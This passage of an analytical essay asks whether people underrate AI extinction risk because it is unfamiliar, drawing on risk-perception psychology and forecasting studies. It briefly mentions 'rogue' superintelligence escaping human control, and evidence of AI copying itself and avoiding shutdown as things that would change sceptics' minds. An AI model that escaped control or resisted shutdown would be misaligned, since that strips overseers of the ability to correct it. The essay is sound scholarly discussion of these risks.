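A bar this low lets in too many scenarios. All 1,000 in the invented example clear it, since each has a 0.5% chance of being real, which is 50,000 times as high as one in 10 million. Even if there were evidence against a scenario that was 1,000 times more likely to turn up if the danger were unreal than if it were real, the scenario would still be about 50 times above the bar. Only 5 of the 1,000 are real, and Price's rule alone doesn't help anyone find them.

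The philosopher Christian Munthe had made a similar complaint in 2015 on his blog, Philosophical Comment. He wrote that there are innumerable merely possible catastrophes and innumerable technologies that might prevent them. Placing substantial bets on all of them would spread the money too thin to matter, he argued, and would leave less for better-understood problems such as global poverty. He compared the reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is so great, and asked why people who reason this way weren't all attending mass. Debunking Denialism makes the same comparison against Häggström, adding that Pascal also thought the probability of God's existence was unknown.

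A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, offers a partial defense. Engineers work hard to prevent building collapses that may happen only about once in a million structure-years, and people praise them for it, so a low probability doesn't make a precaution absurd. But engineers have long experience with many buildings and know how they collapse, so their estimates rest on much more evidence than a one-in-a-million estimate for an unprecedented event.

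Price also has an answer to Munthe, although he doesn't present it as one. For novel risks, he advises listening to the people best placed to know, and he observes that those worried about AI include leading scientists in the field. This narrows the list, but it does so with evidence, in this case expert testimony, and Price concedes that there are major figures on both sides.

How many scenarios people should take seriously also depends on what they would then have to do. Studying a doubtful danger takes only a few researchers, but halting an industry or attacking another country requires much stronger grounds. In his 2016 book, Häggström discussed an extreme case in which an American president learns of a one-in-a-million chance that a madman in Germany can set off a doomsday weapon. Simple arithmetic favors killing everyone in Germany. According to Debunking Denialism, Häggström rejected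 that conclusion because he held that some acts are wrong whatever the result of the calculation.

Häggström has since moved further from arguments of this kind. In a 2025 paper he calculates that a product with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would kill 8,000 on average, but he does not base a prohibition on that calculation alone. He puts the present risk from AI in double-digit percentages and thinks developers should have to show that it is small before they release a model. He admits that no reliable estimates exist. But if he is even roughly right, nobody needs a special principle about tiny probabilities, because a 10% chance of extinction is alarming without one.

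### The warning turned around

People worried about AI can also expect the wrong catastrophe. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that too much of the debate is about "rogue" superintelligence, an AI that escapes human control. He thinks many people find that implausible and so mistakenly dismiss the risk of extinction altogether. In his view, the basic danger is that superintelligence would give power to whoever has it and make dangerous technologies much easier to build.

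Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a rogue-AI catastrophe at 1% and, if asked, would put the chance of one caused by people misusing AI at 5%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is about 6%. A sceptic who has heard only about rogue AI will put the total risk at 1%. This resembles Schelling's poverty of expectations, although here those sounding the alarm share the blame, because they have made one scenario so vivid that people treat it as the whole risk. Fearon avoids this mistake because he still worries about homemade weapons, even though he has no settled view on rogue AI.

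Other critics think that talk of extinction crowds out the harms AI is doing now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. The Nature editorial and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru have both made this case. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as the causal claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, and turning companies and politicians toward the future. They find no evidence for the link to investment. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on the dangers of advanced AI, though their point about ChatGPT is sensible. Even if the critics are right about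 distraction, that is a reason to divide attention differently and doesn't make a catastrophe less likely.

Taking an unfamiliar danger seriously can also create another danger. Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence will tend to dismiss it as science fiction. They think this may lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control. But it may also make a preventive war less likely, since a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has little reason to bomb a rival's data centers to prevent it.

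## Do people underrate dangers because they are unfamiliar?

Schelling's warning is partly a claim about how people think, and so is the prediction that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Schelling had no experiments to cite, but psychologists have since run several relevant ones. They suggest that people neglect dangers nobody has mentioned to them, but often overrate strange dangers once they hear about them.

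### The car that wouldn't start

The best experimental evidence for Schelling's claim comes from a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, which *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein 1980) describes again along with related work. The researchers showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches, for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

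Other students saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. One version left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students with the full tree had attributed a combined 46.8% of failures to those three branches and "other", so students with the pruned tree should have put 46.8% under "other". They put 14.0%. A second version left out the battery, the fuel system and the engine. Students given that version should have put 61.1% under "other", but they put 22.7%.

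Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience assigned 21.5% to "other" when they should have assigned 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students, which is a little harsh, since the mechanics gave about half the right figure and the students only about a third. The result closest to Schelling's concern came from a follow-up study, in which leaving some causes off the tree also made people think a car was less likely to fail to start at all.

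The "right" figures are estimates from people who saw the full tree, not repair records, so the experiment tests people's consistency rather than their knowledge of cars. The full tree may also have raised those estimates. The same researchers found that people attributed about 30% more failures to a set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. But even if the 46.8% was inflated by that much, the right figure would be 36%, still far above 14%.

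Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, attributed the shortfall mainly to causes that didn't come to mind, and partly to confusion about which heading a cause belonged under. They also tested another possible explanation, that the students trusted whoever drew the chart to have named the main causes. They varied how credible the chart's origins seemed, and found that trust did not explain the shortfall.

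The missing causes were familiar, however. The second pruned tree left out the battery, which students with the full tree considered the most common cause, and most drivers know that batteries go flat. So people can neglect a danger they know well if nothing brings it to mind. That is poverty of expectations, and it describes Washington in November 1941, when officials who had written about a raid on Hawaii months earlier were no longer thinking about one. The result doesn't show that people treat unfamiliarity as a sign of improbability.

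Research on floods comes closer to showing that. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated the floods they had recently experienced as the upper limit of what could happen. He blamed much of the difficulty in improving flood control on people's inability to conceive of floods that had never occurred. Sales of earthquake insurance also jump after an earthquake and decline as memories fade. These people knew that floods and earthquakes happen, but they seem to have discounted those outside their own experience.

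### Strange dangers with names

Other research suggests the opposite. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate common ones. The participants were students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group. In results from this research reprinted by Slovic and colleagues, participants estimated on average that botulism killed 183 Americans a year, when it killed about two. Their average estimate for strokes was about 7,100 deaths a year, when the actual number was about 209,000.

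Fear may not explain all of this, since people who don't know the figures tend to guess somewhere in the middle, which is too high for botulism and too low for strokes. But participants also judged homicide about as common as death by stroke, when strokes actually killed 11 times as many people. Slovic and colleagues found the same slant in two newspapers, which printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease.

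Slovic's later work dealt with new technologies. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) described hazards along two dimensions. One is how unknown a hazard is, which covers whether it is new, observable and understood by science. The other is how dreaded it is, which covers whether it is fatal, catastrophic and hard to reduce. A course handout for *Honors 101* at California State University, Sacramento, reproduces the scheme, with genetically engineered food as the example of an unknown hazard, bees as a known one and nuclear power as a dreaded one. Nuclear power was also fairly new and poorly understood by the public, yet people feared it a great deal, which is evidence against the view that people generally discount unfamiliar dangers.

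Dread may matter more than novelty, though. Students and League members rated 30 hazards and gave the highest risk ratings to those they dreaded and those whose accidents they expected to be fatal. Slovic and colleagues say people often underestimate the risks of diagnostic X-rays, which are similar to those of nuclear power. They suspect that nuclear power suffers from its association with nuclear weapons. But X-rays are also more familiar than nuclear power, so this comparison can't show whether dread or novelty explains the difference.

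People can also call something risky because the harm would be great, without thinking it probable, and Schelling was writing about probability. In surveys, though, opponents of nuclear power evidently did consider a serious reactor accident probable. They expected one within their lifetimes, and thought it might kill hundreds of thousands of people or even millions.

Slovic and colleagues explain both the neglect and the alarm by the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging an event likely when they can easily imagine or remember examples of it. An event that nobody has mentioned is hard to imagine, so it seems unlikely. Describing it makes it easier to imagine, so it seems more likely, even if the description contains no evidence that it is. Slovic and colleagues give the example of an engineer who defends burying nuclear waste in salt by going through all the improbable ways it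 could leak. The audience may leave thinking that more things could go wrong than they had realized.

Something like this happened to the scientists who first raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. At first, people praised them for being responsible. Then the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and critics turned on the scientists.

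If this is right, a planner who ignores a strange danger and a citizen who panics about it may differ mainly in whether someone has described it to them. Schelling's loop would then be real, because planners who never examine a contingency would keep thinking it unlikely. But examining it could raise their estimate even if they found no evidence.

### Scenarios that add up to more than 100%

Schelling wanted planners to consider a wider range of contingencies. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts do something similar, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that working through scenarios led them to assign probabilities that summed to more than 100%, even though only one of the outcomes could happen.

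Suppose a planner puts the chance of war next year at 20% and the chance of peace at 80%. She then lists three ways a war could start, and judges a blockade 15% likely, a border clash 12% and a coup 8%. These add up to a 35% chance of war, so if she leaves peace at 80%, her total is 115%. If she scales everything down to total 100%, war is still at about 30%, up from 20%, though she has learned nothing new about the adversary.

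The higher figure may be the more accurate one. Her original 20% may have been too low because she wasn't thinking about blockades and coups, and the students gave "other" too little for the same kind of reason. She can see from the arithmetic that her numbers are inconsistent, but to decide which to change she needs evidence, such as how often blockades have led to wars.

Tetlock and other researchers tried to get the benefits of scenarios without the inflated probabilities. In a later forecasting tournament, they taught participants to consider more possible futures and also to check that their probabilities didn't add up to more than 100%. Only people who write down numbers can make that check, and in *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) argues that foreign policy officials often avoid doing so. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba at the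 Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Kennedy took this as an endorsement, but the officer who wrote it later said the chiefs had thought the odds were about three in ten.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The closest test of Schelling's idea on AI is a study reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts on the subject. The 11 worried participants were all experts recruited through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks they all read background material, made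 forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said any changes they made were not due to arguments they had heard during the project. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between them.

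Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the scepticism of these 11 people. If they had doubted the danger because they had never examined it, 80 hours of examination should have moved them by more than 0.02 percentage points. Most of them weren't new to the subject either, since the superforecasters had apparently debated it in a larger tournament that the institute ran in 2022. The institute chose the 11 for their disagreement, so they are not a sample of sceptics in general.

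People often cling to their views in such exercises, whatever the subject. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), a survey of scholars who had worked with their critics, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the more dogmatic of Tetlock's experts, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, changed their views only 19% as much as they should have when events surprised them.

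But if the arguments had justified raising an estimate from 0.1% to 10%, even a sceptic stubborn enough to move only 19% of the way would have finished at about 2%. The median sceptic finished at 0.12%, and probably thought the arguments were weak.

The sceptics' other forecasts also make it hard to accuse them of dismissing AI as too strange. They gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, slightly higher than the worried group's estimate. They gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the worried group. The two groups disagreed much more about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

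The sceptics and the worried group both reasoned from things that had already happened, and disagreed about which of them AI would resemble, so relying on the familiar does not set the sceptics apart. The institute reports that the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics also named evidence that would change their minds, such as tests showing that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, which suggests they had not ruled the danger out because it was strange.

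*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyzes what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI. The guests had presumably thought about AI a good deal. The paper also attributes much of their disagreement over existential risk to different beliefs about cause and effect, rather than to unfamiliarity.

A better complaint about the 0.12% is that it is very low for a question this hard. Slovic and colleagues quote the physicist John Holdren, who made a similar complaint in 1976 about the tiny accident probabilities computed for nuclear reactors. He argued that reactors were so complex that the safety analysis might well contain serious errors, and that this possibility made the figures meaningless. If a sceptic allows a 5% chance that her whole approach to AI is mistaken, and thinks the risk would then be 10%, this alone contributes 0.5%, about four times the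 median estimate. The sceptics may already have allowed for this, and many of them considered even their own figures worryingly high.

According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that had since occurred. This looks like a failure to expect something unprecedented, though the experts in the tournament had underestimated progress too. Faster progress would also not necessarily have changed the sceptics' minds about catastrophe. In the 2023 study, progress in many AI capabilities mattered little to the disagreement.

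### An hour at Harvard

Newcomers change their minds much more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if its developers went largely unhindered.

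| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

How much people had heard about the danger beforehand was not significantly related to their first estimates of it, although Schelling's warning suggests that those who knew little would start lower. The median first estimate was already around 50%. But these people had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The people Schelling's warning is about, those who find the idea absurd, presumably stayed at home.

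After the talk, those who had previously heard only a little raised their estimates most and gained the most confidence in them. By the end of the evening, people who knew less tended to give higher estimates than people who knew more. The newcomers may have been hearing good arguments that the others had already taken into account. Or perhaps an hour of vivid description affected them the way Slovic's engineer affects his audience. The survey can't distinguish these explanations. A second survey some months later would help, since a vivid impression should fade faster than a good argument. Only ten people called themselves experts, and two of them changed their answers. Soares was also reporting on the effects of his own talk.

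### Is AI catastrophe still unfamiliar?

Many Americans take the danger seriously when asked about it. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey.

Such polls suggest that many people don't find the idea absurd, but they don't show that people have examined it seriously, in Schelling's sense. They also don't measure how probable people think extinction is, since someone who puts the chance at 2% can reasonably want governments to make preventing it a priority. And a pollster who asks about extinction from AI has already named the danger, so the answers show little about how often people think of it unprompted.

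Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, think people may be worrying too much about superintelligence. They call it a charismatic threat, after the sociologist Max Weber's term for leaders who seem to have superhuman powers. Their main example is Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. They also draw on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about Skynet leaves less worry for climate change, which kills without a recognizable villain.

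Agar and Vilaça distinguish two kinds of causes that can change how much people worry about a threat. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, and an extrinsic cause is anything else, such as a popular film. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus infects people and destroys civilization, might have made viewers worry more about fungi. But *Scientific American* reported that no fungus of that kind infects mammals, so the series gave viewers no reason to worry more. A study that found infected mice would have been an intrinsic cause. Agar and Vilaça count ChatGPT's abilities as an intrinsic cause for slightly more worry about AI, and suspect that films account for some of the rest of the increase.

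This useful distinction applies to reassurance as well as to alarm. A film can make a danger seem silly as easily as it can make it seem likely, and officials who hear "Skynet" may stop listening. Agar and Vilaça acknowledge that ignorance of the future sometimes inspires hope and sometimes fear, but when they discuss AI, they cover only the fear in any detail.

Agar and Vilaça also acknowledge that they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without an estimate, they can show that some of the worry has bad causes, but not that people worry too much. If the real risk is 10%, people frightened by *Terminator* may be about as worried as they should be, even if their reason is poor. Agar and Vilaça allow for something similar with climate change, where they say a film without new evidence might bring public worry closer to the right level.

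Their remedy is "imagination insurance", which means asking people from many cultures to think of as many routes to extinction as possible before anyone decides how much to worry about each. Schelling would probably have approved, since it counters poverty of expectations. But a long list of vividly imagined catastrophes also inflated the probabilities given by Tetlock's experts, so whoever draws up the list would need to check what the estimates add up to.
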